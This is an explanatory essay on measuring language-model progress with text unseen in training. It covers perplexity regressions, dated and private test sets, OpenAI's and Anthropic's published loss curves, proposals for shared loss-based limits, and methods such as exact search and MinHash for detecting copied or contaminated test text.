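Log-perplexity and release date together account for 90% of the variation in ECI scores among the 19 models (R² = 0.90). The estimate of *c* is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. If two base models predict new text equally well but the finished version of one came out a year after the other, the later one should score about 6.9 points higher. Better post-training is the obvious explanation, although *c* also includes any other improvements over time that perplexity doesn't reflect.

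Ivanov estimated that the best open-weight reasoning models had been improving by 13.3 points a year overall, with a 90% interval of 11.6 to 14.9. The 6.9 points are 52% of that, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same pattern held for closed models, which Ivanov calls far from given, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Simple changes to the method barely changed the 52% estimate. Harsher ones, such as using only one lab's models, sometimes changed it more, but 52% always stayed within the error bars.

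The test text consisted of three mixes of three datasets each: web text, code, and miscellaneous material of the sort used in pretraining. Perplexities on the three mixes correlated strongly, and the choice of mix hardly changed the result. Perplexities on the nine individual datasets also correlated, but not always as strongly. The philosopher Toby Ord criticized OpenAI's curve, arguing that a test on code makes recent models look better than they are because developers now train them more on code. Ivanov concludes that this probably matters little. That is reassuring for the trend across 19 models, but it doesn't show how much the choice of text matters when comparing two particular models.

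Agreement between the mixes is weaker evidence against contamination. If a developer's crawl ran later than its stated cutoff, it probably collected new web pages, code and miscellaneous text alike, which would skew the results on all three mixes in the same direction.

If the newer models had seen some of the test text, and this lowered their measured log-perplexity by *d* for each later year of release, the regression would return *c* − *bd* instead of *c*. It would attribute part of the newer models' progress to better prediction when the real cause was recall. The same would happen if older models did worse on new pages merely because the web had changed since their training. Either error would make 6.9 too low, so correcting it would strengthen Ivanov's finding that models improve substantially at fixed perplexity.

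Ivanov discloses less about the pages than about the statistics. The text of the post does not name the nine datasets, give their sizes or explain how Ivanov established that they are newer than every model's cutoff. It also does not mention a search for copies of older text. The code repository includes the scraping scripts but not the pages, so anyone who wants to check a page's date has to ask Ivanov for the data.

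Ivanov promises only that the text is newer than the models' training cutoffs. It would have been useful to know whether the text is also newer than their releases. The last of the 19 models came out in July 2026, and Ivanov published at the end of November. Text from the four months in between would be newer than every release, so a wrong cutoff date could not affect it.

### Earlier tests on dated text

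*LatestEval* built a reading test from new text. Its pipeline finds sentences that define a term, summarise the text, explain a purpose, give an example or make a prediction, and takes answers from them, mostly with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4. It then replaces each sentence with a placeholder, so that a model cannot simply copy the answer, and has GPT-4 fill in a question template. The five question types come from a count of 1,000 real user queries about documents, 471 of which asked for explanations, details or comparisons. The texts from the first week of July 2023 yielded 6,899 questions.

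The same paper compared the perplexities of five base models, two small OPT models and three sizes of LLaMA, to show that older tests had leaked. Two reading tests, BoolQ and QuAC, had about the same perplexity as WikiText, a set of old Wikipedia articles that developers often train on. New Wikipedia articles had a much higher perplexity. On a third reading test, SQuADv2, the smaller models had about the same perplexity as on new Wikipedia articles, while the larger models had a lower one. The paper attributes this to larger models memorising more. Perplexity on the LatestEval passages was at least as high as on new Wikipedia articles.

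The comparison is convincing for BoolQ, which draws heavily on Wikipedia, because old and new text of the same kind differed so much. It is less convincing for LatestEval's own passages, which come from scientific papers, news and software manuals. Such texts may have a higher perplexity than encyclopedia articles even if a model has seen them.

For the open models in the study, the dates guaranteed that the passages were new, since those models were already out. The experimenters excluded Llama 2 because its developers had reported using data from as late as July 2023. New passages could still produce flawed questions. Annotators checked 783 questions and found that about 5% had answers that were not faithful to the passage, and about 6% had become unanswerable once the key sentence was removed. Models also sometimes gave the correct meaning of a term when nothing left in the passage explained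 it, presumably because they had learned the term elsewhere.

Li and colleagues scored 14 base models by how far they could compress dated text, instead of asking them questions. Their material covers the 83 months from January 2017 to November 2023. They saved monthly versions of 500 Wikipedia articles and collected news from the BBC's front page, scientific papers from arXiv, and code from 75 popular GitHub projects. For the code, they used only files that were new or had changed by more than half that month. They also tried images and audio, but the models compressed these so badly that the files ended up larger than the originals.

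Their clearest result comes from comparing LLaMA, whose training data probably ended in 2020, with Llama 2, whose pretraining data ended in September 2022. The two did about equally well on text from the years both had covered. After 2020, LLaMA's compression of both Wikipedia and BBC text got rapidly worse, while Llama 2's stayed steady on BBC news until its own cutoff and then worsened sharply. Both models processed the same articles, so harder articles cannot explain why their results diverged at LLaMA's cutoff. The difference in their training data is by far the most likely reason.

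To compare all 14 models, Li and colleagues treated 2017 to 2022 as the training period and 2023 as the test period. The table shows the compressed size as a percentage of the original in each period for three of the models, where lower is better.

| | Wikipedia | BBC News | Code | arXiv |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-65B | 3.57 → 4.67 | 7.24 → 7.99 | 3.30 → 3.76 | 8.39 → 8.38 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.37 → 4.00 | 6.66 → 7.37 | 3.50 → 3.77 | 8.30 → 8.24 |
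| Mistral-7B | 7.53 → 7.64 | 7.43 → 7.83 | 3.95 → 4.04 | 8.46 → 8.37 |

All 14 models did worse on news and code from 2023 than on earlier news and code, but slightly better on scientific papers from 2023 than on earlier ones. Li and colleagues suggest that papers differ because their style stays consistent over the years. The gap depends heavily on the source, so a tester who used only arXiv would have seen no sign of the cutoff.

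The Wikipedia column also shows that a recent date does not guarantee new text. The 500 articles averaged 55,000 characters in 2017 and 61,000 in 2023, so much of the text in the later versions is probably old. LLaMA-65B had probably memorised long stretches of it. This would explain why it compressed the 2023 versions to 4.67% but the 2023 news only to 7.99%, while the much smaller Mistral-7B compressed both almost equally well.

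Choosing 2023 as the test period was partly a guess. Of the nine model families, only Llama 2 had an exact stated cutoff, and Li and colleagues estimated LLaMA's from the crawls it used. For the other seven, they assumed that developers had not yet collected much text from 2023. That is plausible for models released in September 2023, but less so for the Yi models, which came out in November, the last month in the test data.

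Li and colleagues also checked whether compression agrees with benchmarks. For seven models of about 7 billion parameters, compression of 2023 code gave the same ranking as the programming test HumanEval, except that LLaMA and Llama 2 swapped places (rank correlation 0.96). Compression of arXiv papers agreed less well with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge (0.75). Most of that disagreement comes from InternLM-7B, which ranked fourth on MMLU and last on arXiv. It may have been better at exams than at English scientific prose, or MMLU questions may have leaked into its training data. Seven models are too few to settle whether compression agrees with benchmarks, but Tan and colleagues also report a strong association between compression and MMLU accuracy in their much larger test.

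The project's website, LLM-Compressive's *Longitudinal Evaluation of LLMs via Data Compression*, extends the monthly collection into 2024 and adds mathematics as a source.

### Questions about facts that changed

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiLeakBench*, accept the aim of testing on new material but object that a new text may contain only old knowledge. For example, a programming site can republish an old exercise that models may have already seen. The researchers therefore use the date of the fact instead of the date of the page.

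The test questions draw on Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triplets such as "Lionel Messi, member of sports team, Paris Saint-Germain", often with start and end dates. A program looks for triplets whose last part changed after a model's cutoff, such as Messi's team changing to Inter Miami in July 2023. The new value must differ from the old one, which excludes players who return to a former club. The program then finds a version of the relevant Wikipedia article from after the change, checks that the summary mentions both the player and the new club, and asks which team Messi plays for. The model gets the article along with the question. Harder versions add up to seven irrelevant articles or require several steps, such as naming the head coach of Messi's team.

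All of this is automated, so updating the test mostly means downloading a new copy of Wikidata. Three graduate students checked 200 of the questions and judged about 97% of the answers correct.

Wu and colleagues tested 12 models on questions from before and after their cutoffs. Five older models answered 1,090 questions of the simplest type about facts from 2022, and seven newer ones answered 819 about facts from May 2023 to August 2024. Most models did worse on questions from after their cutoffs. In a multiple-choice version that included the outdated answer as an option, Mistral-Nemo-12B's share of correct answers fell from 91.0% to 85.5%, and its share of outdated answers rose from 6.4% to 13.3%. The 819 questions cover five periods, so each percentage is based on about 164 questions, and chance could account for part of the change. The pattern across models is better evidence than any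 one model's results.

The rise in outdated answers also shows that the test measures more than reading. Articles from before the cutoff mostly agree with what the model learned in training, but later articles contradict it, and a model that relies too much on its training will give the old answer.

Wu and colleagues call the test "strictly contamination-free", and their guarantee is stronger than a publication date alone. If a player joined a club in July, no accurate text from March can describe the move as having happened. But clubs and governments often announce a transfer or an appointment weeks before it takes effect, so the answer may already be in the training data of a model whose cutoff falls between the two dates. The cutoffs are also estimates for three of the 12 models. And the guarantee covers only the new fact, because most of the article around it may be years old.

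The stronger guarantee also limits what can be tested. Wu and colleagues kept to questions and answers because it is hard to identify all the knowledge that goes into a summary or a piece of code, let alone date it. Questions about new facts can also be easy, and GPT-4o averaged 94.7% on the multiple-choice ones. The method is hard to apply to predicting whole pages, because each sentence mixes new facts with old ones and ordinary phrasing. Testers who score pages by log loss get far more material but give up control over individual facts.

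## The case for text that was never published

A text can also be unseen because its owner never put it online. A company's internal code or an unpublished manuscript may be ten years old and still be missing from every web crawl. Testers who use this kind of text as a private holdout don't have to prove when it was written. They can also keep using it for years, whereas a public test set is no longer unseen once later models have trained on it.

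A fixed private test set makes progress easier to measure because each model has to be scored only once. Scores on different sets of new pages are not comparable, even when the pages come from the same sources, so a tester who replaces the text every month has to rescore the old models each time. Once a developer withdraws a closed model, only the developer can rescore it.

The age of a private text still matters for interpreting the scores. Code written in 2025 uses software libraries that are absent from the training data of a 2022 model, while the training data of a 2026 model probably includes thousands of public programs that use them. Even if the private code never leaked, the newer model scores better partly because its training data covers the period, as can also happen with new web pages.

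### OpenAI's loss curve

The best-known private holdout consists of code from OpenAI's codebase. In November 2026 Pachocki published the log loss on this code for OpenAI's base models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and one that was then unreleased. Pachocki writes that publishing the figures took some consideration because they give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. According to *understanding perplexity in language model evaluation*, a page of study notes, OpenAI considers its internal codebase the best material for evaluating models.

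oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the reply from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, lists approximate losses for four of the models. It also gives their scores on the AECI, an index of general capability that Anthropic uses.

| Model | Log loss on OpenAI's code | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

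Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the chart shows log loss in nats, so GPT-4o has a perplexity of about 2.47 and GPT-4.5 has about 2.40. The reasoning models o1 and o3 have almost the same loss as GPT-4o, which suggests that OpenAI built them on the same base model or a closely related one.

Don't Worry About the Vase notes that the losses differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception. Steady improvement began with GPT-5.3.

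Two days after OpenAI's post, Cotra and Denain, working with Cunningham at the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the data. Loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The annual improvement in perplexity rises from about 2% to about 14%. At the later rate, a gain as large as that from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 takes a little over two months. They left the unreleased model out of the fit, so the acceleration does not depend on it.

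The change of pace is large, but the slope after the break is uncertain. OpenAI published figures for only 13 models, and most of the period they cover is before the break, so the steep line depends on a few points. GPT-5.5, from 2026, also scores about the same as GPT-4.5, from early 2025, so part of the recent fall only brought OpenAI's models back to a level GPT-4.5 had already reached. A curve of the lowest loss to date would bend less sharply than METR's.

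The timing may also have a fairly ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a forum reply to METR, gw (2026) points to a model code-named Spud, which appeared around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and gw considers it common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during the two years before. If this account is right, much of the fall came from delayed progress arriving at once, and one should not extend the steep line far into 2027. gw doesn't claim to know this, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat.

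gw's account also gives some support to the test itself. The loss started to fall quickly at about the time when other evidence indicates that OpenAI had fixed its pretraining, which is what a working measure of pretraining should show.

### Whether the code produced the bend

Toby Ord objects that recent models train on more code, and he also worries that the curve's shape may be an artifact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase calls such an artifact unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out data.

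A small dataset is a bigger problem for the slow part of the curve than for the steep part. Suppose the difference between two models' losses on a single token has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. With 100,000 independent tokens, the average difference has a standard error of 0.0016. But tokens from the same file are far from independent, so the set may hold only as much information as 1,000 independent tokens, which raises the standard error to 0.016. That is a tenth of the annual fall since February 2026, but almost three-quarters of the annual fall before it. In this hypothetical example, chance could easily distort the early slope and the ratio of 7.1, but it could hardly produce the whole recent drop.

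OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may also have distorted the chart, which may not correct for it. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to split text into fewer tokens. If it split the test code into 2% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code equally well would have a loss about 0.018 higher, enough to hide ten months of progress at the early rate. Progress in the early years would then look slower than it was, and the acceleration larger. However, the tokenizer changed in 2024, so it can't explain the fall in 2026.

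The share of code in training is harder to dismiss. Raschka expects some pretraining gains to come from unglamorous work such as "figuring out how much code to put in the training mix". A larger share of code would presumably lower loss on code more than loss on prose.

Ivanov's study of open-weight models offers the best available reply, because its regression includes the release date. If newer models had a special advantage on code, the regression would give them a smaller bonus for release date when it used perplexities on code than when it used perplexities on web text. Ivanov found nearly the same result with both. This is stronger evidence than the high correlation between the perplexities, which could come mostly from big models being better than small ones at everything.

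The evidence about OpenAI is still indirect. Ivanov's estimate has a wide error range, which could hide a modest advantage on code, and OpenAI may have changed its training mix more than the developers of open models did. OpenAI could largely settle the matter by scoring the same 13 models on a fixed set of unpublished prose. Raschka would also like to see the curve plotted against training compute, which would help distinguish better methods from bigger training runs.

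One could also reply that code is special but is the right thing to measure. Much of the worry about rapid progress concerns AI systems that speed up AI research, and an AI company's codebase is close to the material such systems would work on. If newer models are better mainly at code, that matters to people with this worry. But the curve would then be better evidence about AI research than about how well the models write or reason about medicine.

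### Anthropic's curve and the proposal for shared limits

OpenAI published its curve partly to inform researchers. Pachocki also proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone.

Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, posted Anthropic's own loss curve in reply on 4 December 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, the curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than the earlier ones.

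The values cannot be compared with OpenAI's because each company measured loss on its own code. oaoage concludes that only the slopes are comparable. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, adds that each company also uses its own units and concludes that only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Faisal's conclusion is safer because changing the units also changes the slopes. If OpenAI reported bits per byte instead of nats per token, both of METR's slopes would change, but with a single tokenizer throughout, their ratio would still be 7.1 and the break would still fall in February. The curves can therefore show whether and when each company's loss trend bends, but not which company is improving faster.

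Both curves fall sharply in 2026, which makes it less likely that something peculiar to OpenAI's files caused the drop. This doesn't address Ord's point about training on more code, since both companies tested on code and may have changed their training data in the same way.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. First, loss does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds. In the table above, o3 scores 22 points higher on the AECI than GPT-4o with practically the same loss, and 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 with a worse loss. The effect is smaller but still visible in Anthropic's own models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140.

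Developers can also manipulate a reported loss. A limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be the more dangerous way to gain capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another problem from Anthropic's post, that developers could use the time below the limit to find better ways to train. Anthropic would rather track several things together, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. It intends to share data with OpenAI and others.

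These objections apply to loss on any text, so testing on new web pages would not remove them. The choice of text matters for a more practical reason. Companies can share a limit only if they measure loss on the same text. Anthropic couldn't apply a limit of 0.80 on OpenAI's code, because it doesn't have the code. If OpenAI handed the code over, it would reveal trade secrets to a competitor, and the test set would lose the privacy that made it useful.

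Don't Worry About the Vase argues that scores don't need to be comparable across companies at first, because the change from one model to the next within a family matters most. Such scores would be enough for a rule such as "no more than 0.05 below your last model". But companies that start from different levels would then stop at different levels, and the one in front would keep its lead, which competitors may find hard to accept.

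### Who can check a private test

Outsiders reading OpenAI's chart have to trust that the test files stayed the same from one model to the next, that they never entered the training data, and that nothing very similar did either. The last is the hardest to be sure of, even for OpenAI, because programmers reuse code. An internal codebase probably contains passages copied from public projects, and a company may later publish some of its own code.

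A company might also train on the rest of its codebase while holding back the test files. This would have the same weakness as a random split of a web crawl, because files in one codebase share functions, names and coding style. If a company started doing this in a particular year, its models' loss on the held-back files would drop suddenly that year, and outsiders could not tell from a chart whether the cause was this change or a breakthrough in pretraining.

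One reason to give the company some credit is that researchers who use the set to choose between training methods want it clean, since a leak would lead them to choose badly. That motive is strong when the score is used only for internal research, but weaker when the company's permission to train its next model also depends on it.

Independent evaluators inside the company could check more than any outsider. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They would monitor metrics including how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Pretraining loss is not one of the post's three measurements, but evaluators with that access could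 presumably check it too. They could confirm that the files had not changed and search the training data for copies.

Such a search would be better evidence than a publication date, because it can find an old copy of a text whatever the date on the test page. The public would still have to trust the evaluators' word. The search also would not make the test broader. Even a perfectly clean set from one AI company would contain only that company's code, with its house style and concerns, and nobody outside knows how much of it is, say, machine-learning software rather than ordinary web programming.

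### Private and post-cutoff text compared

| | Private holdout | Post-cutoff pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can verify it | The owner and any evaluators the owner lets in | Anyone with the saved pages and the evidence for their dates |
| How long it lasts | Years, if nobody leaks it or trains on it | Until models arrive that may have trained on the pages |
| Breadth | Usually one organisation's material | Thousands of sites, but only text that is open to the public |
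| Comparability across developers | Timing and shape of trends only, unless they share the text | Direct, if all models score the same pages and the measure adjusts for tokenizers |

The advantages in the right-hand column are smaller for closed models. Anyone can check the pages, but only the developer can compute a closed base model's loss on them, so the public has to trust the reported score. Ivanov could avoid this problem only by leaving out closed models.

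A private set is better for a company that wants to know whether its latest base model beats the one from two years ago, because the company knows its own training data and can keep the text fixed. New public pages are better for comparing companies, and so for setting any limit that applies to all of them. A private set's narrowness is easier to fix than its secrecy, because a company could add prose from internal reports and support messages without showing anything to outsiders.

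### A possible combination

An outside body could try to get some of the advantages of both, possibly with the following design, which none of the proposals above includes. The body would collect new pages from many sites after the release of every model it planned to test, and keep its selection secret until it had scored the models. Before scoring, it would publish a hash of the whole set so that it could not later swap pages unnoticed. Afterwards it would release the addresses, the capture times and, where copyright allowed, the text. Outsiders could then check the dates and rerun the test on open models.

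Secrecy would protect these pages less than it protects internal code. They are on the open web, so crawlers can collect them whether or not anyone knows they are in a test. The body could hide only which pages it chose. This would stop developers from preparing for those pages in particular, but the body would still need a fresh set for later models.

Closed models would be the main difficulty. Either the companies would have to give the body special access to their base models' token probabilities, or the body's staff would have to run the test on the companies' machines. Running the test there would expose the text to the developer's systems, so it would be prudent to retire each set after one round. Evaluators already working inside the companies could do the scoring with little extra access.

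To track progress over years, the body could add a second, permanent part made of unpublished text, perhaps bought from publishers, law firms and software companies in different industries. This part would be broader than one AI company's code, and every developer could use it without giving its own code to a rival. But it would have to stay secret for as long as the body used it, so the public could never check it as they could the released pages.

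Ivanov's unpublished set of recent text already resembles the first part of this design, but one researcher built it for a single study of open models. A test that companies agreed to be bound by would also need a budget, rules for choosing pages and someone to settle disputes about scores.

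## Whether a new page contains new text

A page's date shows when the page appeared, but its text may be years older. A test set made up entirely of pages created after the training cutoff can therefore still contain text that the models trained on.

If the text on a new page also appeared elsewhere before the training cutoff, the model may have memorised it, which is contamination. If both copies are newer than the cutoff, the model has seen neither, but the tester counts the same text twice. Published figures on copied web text often mix these two cases.

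### How old text gets onto new pages

Sometimes all the text on a new page is old, because a site has moved or the new owner of a domain has restored its former pages. More often, only some of the text is old. For example, a new shop may paste in the manufacturer's description of a kettle, a blog may take its privacy policy from a template, or an article may quote a speech. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) mentions licences that differ only in a few names, and filler text written for search engines and repeated across websites. Test sets built from newly registered domains are probably the most affected, because many of those domains are shops.

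News sites often copy from each other. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher because their sample held only about 28% of the collection, so many near-copies were missing. Of the 150 linked pairs they labelled, 52 were the same news agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were licensed in some other way, and 8 reproduced the same press release. Another 27 were false matches on boilerplate such as login pages and paywall notices.

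These copies mostly cause double counting rather than contamination. Outlets usually run an agency story within about a day of each other, so if one copy is newer than the cutoff, nearly all of them are. The 37,705 linked articles formed 12,243 groups, and keeping one article from each would shrink the sample by 12.7%. This is worth doing because a story that ran at 30 outlets would otherwise count 30 times. But the 18.9% figure is a poor measure of how much of today's news a model has already seen. Old text probably enters news in smaller pieces, such as background paragraphs that reporters reuse from earlier stories about the same trial.

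Reposted tests are a clearer case of contamination, because the test is old even when the page is new. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* tracks the share of a test's questions that appear almost verbatim in each of six Common Crawl snapshots from 2025. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the share was 0.7%, 74.2% and 7.3% in three consecutive snapshots. For AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, it ranged from 3.3% to 40%. The web as a whole can't have changed that quickly, so some snapshots probably happened to include a few pages that contained much of the test. If such a page is new, it passes the date checks and may add hundreds of old problems to the test set.

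### Searching for exact copies

The most direct check is to search for pieces of the page in a large body of older text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made this practical for 46 terabytes of web text. The method treats every position in the text as the start of a string and sorts these strings alphabetically. This places all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so a program can count them without reading the whole collection. A full sorted list would take several times as much space as the text, but the compressed version takes 44% as much.

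One way to check a test item against a collection of text is to cut the item into overlapping strings of 50 characters, each starting one word after the last, and compute the share that occurs in the collection. This method labels an item dirty if the share is at least 80%, clean if it is below 20%, and suspicious in between. A tester can do the same with a web page. The share is then a rough measure of how much of the page was copied.

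The search is exact and case-sensitive, so someone who copies a page can evade it with small changes. A fifty-character string is about eight English words long, and changing one word breaks every string that contains it, so changing one word in eight would hide nearly the whole page from the search.

Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, developed a search that tolerates such changes. It represents words as vectors, with "gold" close to "silver", and builds variants of a phrase word by word, dropping those that never occur in the collection. They checked 2,564 test questions against 1.4 trillion tokens of web text. Exact search flagged 338 questions. The soft search flagged 36 more, and 29 of those were real copies, including 11 that were the same problem with different numbers. For example, one test question gives the sum and difference of two numbers as 25 and 11,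 while the web page had 139 and 19, followed by the solution. The soft search compares text word by word, so it cannot match "U.S." to "United States".

One can also search Common Crawl without downloading its text. Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, searched Bing for test questions with their answers, then checked whether the addresses of the matching pages were in Common Crawl's index. The index was 2.5 terabytes, while the crawl grew by about 20 terabytes a month. They found between 1.1% and 45.8% of the items in six tests this way. For a new page, the tester would search for a few distinctive sentences and check whether any matching page's address is in an older index. This misses copies that have since gone offline, and a listed address doesn't prove that the sentence was already on the page when the crawler visited. Looking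 up only the new page's own address would miss copies at other addresses.

### Finding near-copies with MinHash

MinHash is the standard way to find whole pages that are nearly the same. It reduces each page to a short list of numbers and compares the lists. Take two shop notices:

- A: the shop is closed on Monday and Tuesday
- B: the shop is closed on Monday and Wednesday

The program first cuts each text into overlapping sequences of words, called shingles. Shingles are often five words long, but this example uses three. Each notice has six shingles, and five of them appear in both, so there are seven different shingles in total. The Jaccard similarity of the two texts is the number of shared shingles divided by this total, which is 5/7, or about 0.71.

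A hash function then gives each shingle a number that looks random but is always the same for that shingle. The program keeps only the lowest number for each text and repeats this with several hash functions.

| Shingle | Found in | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the shop is | both | 41 | 54 | 8 |
| shop is closed | both | 17 | 23 | 66 |
| is closed on | both | 88 | 12 | 31 |
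| closed on Monday | both | 62 | 91 | 45 |
| on Monday and | both | 35 | 77 | 93 |
| Monday and Tuesday | A only | 9 | 38 | 50 |
| Monday and Wednesday | B only | 70 | 60 | 19 |
| **Lowest in A** | | 9 | 12 | 8 |
| **Lowest in B** | | 17 | 12 | 8 |

The lowest numbers agree for two of the three functions, so the estimate is 0.67. Under each function, the lowest of all seven numbers is equally likely to belong to any shingle. If it belongs to one of the five shared shingles, it is the lowest in both texts. Otherwise, the two lowest numbers differ. The probability of agreement is therefore 5/7, which is the Jaccard similarity. With 100 functions, the standard error would be about 0.045.

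Comparing every pair of pages in a large collection would still take too long, so programs put the numbers into groups and look only at pairs that match on at least one whole group. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual training set, uses 14 groups of eight. Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026), in *RefinedGAW*, a collection of German academic web pages, use the same setting and give the probability that it flags a pair with similarity *s*:

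probability = 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

The chance that a pair is flagged is 5% for a similarity of 0.5, 56% for 0.7 and 92% for 0.8. For the two shop notices it would be 63%. Idahl and colleagues also computed the exact similarity for samples of flagged pairs, leaving out identical texts. Only 19% to 67% of the pairs reached 0.8, depending on the collections compared. A tester should therefore compute the exact similarity before dropping a page.

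MinHash is poor at finding a copied passage inside a longer page. Suppose a new 1,000-word page includes a 300-word product description, and an older page contains only that description. The two pages' similarity is about 0.3, and the setting above would flag such a pair less than once in a thousand times. Exact search finds the passage easily, so it makes sense to use both methods.

### Paraphrases, translations and private training data

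Neither method finds thoroughly reworded text. Metales and colleagues edited 200 articles the way newspapers edit agency stories, cutting the credit, the first line and the last 30%. MinHash linked 92% of the edited articles to their originals. They then had three language models rewrite the same articles while keeping every fact, name and number, and MinHash linked none of the 600 rewrites. The published filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried, even when combined, removed only 10.9% of the reworded duplicates for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

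Translations are just as hard to find. *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that its search for overlapping text will not find translated or paraphrased test items. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a training set machine-translated into many languages, warns that such searches can miss translated test items, which can still raise scores.

Better tools exist, but they either work only on some kinds of copying or take a lot of computing time. Metales and colleagues also checked what share of the names, numbers and quotations in an article were missing from an earlier one. A rule that treated an article as a copy if fewer than 40% of these details were new caught 91% of one model's rewrites and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. But it caught just 17% of the cases in which journalists had worked from the same source, because journalists usually add their own details. Spiesberger and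 colleagues converted 260 gigabytes of training data into vectors that represent meaning, which took about two days on eight H100 processors. At that rate, the 46 terabytes that Xu and colleagues indexed would take almost a year.

The effect of a paraphrase depends on the kind of test. It can give away the answer to a question. In a prediction test, a model trained on the original can predict the names and figures in the paraphrase more easily, but it has not been trained on the new wording. Magic relied on this when it had another company's model reword or summarise well-known documents, to test knowledge of them without rewarding memorised strings. Paraphrases should therefore lower log loss much less than verbatim copies do, although none of these studies measured how much less.

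The more serious gap for prediction tests is that most training data are not public, so searches have to use open crawls as a substitute. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes, which is less than 5% of the size of Common Crawl (about a petabyte, by their estimate), and developers also train on material that no crawl contains. Finding no match is therefore weak evidence that the text is new to a model. A match doesn't prove contamination either, because the developer may have filtered that page out.

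### How common copied text is

Builders of training sets report many duplicates in web crawls. *Olmo 3* (2025) removed 66% of the documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots as exact duplicates, then 24% of the rest with MinHash. Idahl and colleagues removed 86% of the web pages from 26 crawls of German university sites as exact duplicates. Much of this duplication comes from crawlers saving the same unchanged page repeatedly. A tester who accepts only pages first captured recently has already excluded most of these repeat captures.

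A more useful measure is how much of a fresh crawl's text earlier crawls did not contain. For the German sites in June 2025, this was 40.5% of the tokens on web pages but only 8.3% of those in PDF files. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026), a study of South Slavic web texts, found that 82% of the texts in a new crawl had no near-duplicate in the crawl from two years before.

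The two studies differ partly because Idahl and colleagues compared the June 2025 crawl with 25 earlier crawls of the same group of sites, while the South Slavic study had only one earlier crawl for comparison. In both studies, some of the "new" text may be old text that the earlier crawls missed.

Neither study looked only at new pages, so a tester has to measure the share of copied pages in their own test set. One way is to search the web by hand for sentences from 200 randomly chosen pages. If the search finds no older copy of any page, the true share is probably below 1.5%, provided that the search would have found the copies.

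### What a little old text does to a score

Suppose that a model scores 0.640 bits per byte on clean pages and 0.200 on pages it has memorised, and that memorised pages make up 5% of the test set. Its average is

0.95 × 0.640 + 0.05 × 0.200 = 0.618

The score improves by 0.022, or 3.4%, although the model is no better at predicting new text. The 5% is a share of bytes. If 5% of the pages were copies and were half as long as the others, they would make up 2.6% of the bytes and the score would improve by 0.011.

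Differences between strong models can be smaller than 0.022. Magic scored four large open base models on recent research papers, and the scores ranged from 0.404 to 0.421, a spread of 0.017. The spread was only 0.004 on private code, but it was 0.091 on solutions to maths problems, where a shift of 0.022 would matter less.

The comparison with research papers is slightly unfair, because clean papers have a loss below 0.640 to begin with, so memorising them lowers their loss by less. But DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.404 and Nemotron 3 Ultra 0.406. If Nemotron alone had memorised another 1% of the text, with a loss of 0.200 bits per byte on that portion, it would have ranked ahead of DeepSeek.

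Old text changes a ranking only when it helps some models more than others. If two models have memorised the same 5% of the test text and score 0.200 and 0.300 on it, the old text adds just 0.005 to the difference between their overall scores. Li, Guerin and Lin found that larger models tended to gain more from contaminated questions, so the bias probably favours larger models.

This problem matters less for Ivanov's study. Its models vary so much in size that their losses presumably differ by much more than 0.022. A few percent of old text would therefore hardly change the overall trend, though it could still reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

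### How strictly to filter

Removing a page that entirely copies an older one is uncontroversial, but it is harder to decide what to do with a page that mixes old and new text.

Magic dropped every document that shared a string of 96 characters with its own training data, or whose Jaccard similarity to a training document exceeded a "sensitive threshold". Such a strict filter makes sense for a company that wants to know how well its model generalises. The filter does not cover the rival models' training data, but if those models had seen some of the test documents, that would inflate their scores and bias the comparison against Magic, which claims to have beaten them. An outside tester can't run such a filter without access to the training data.

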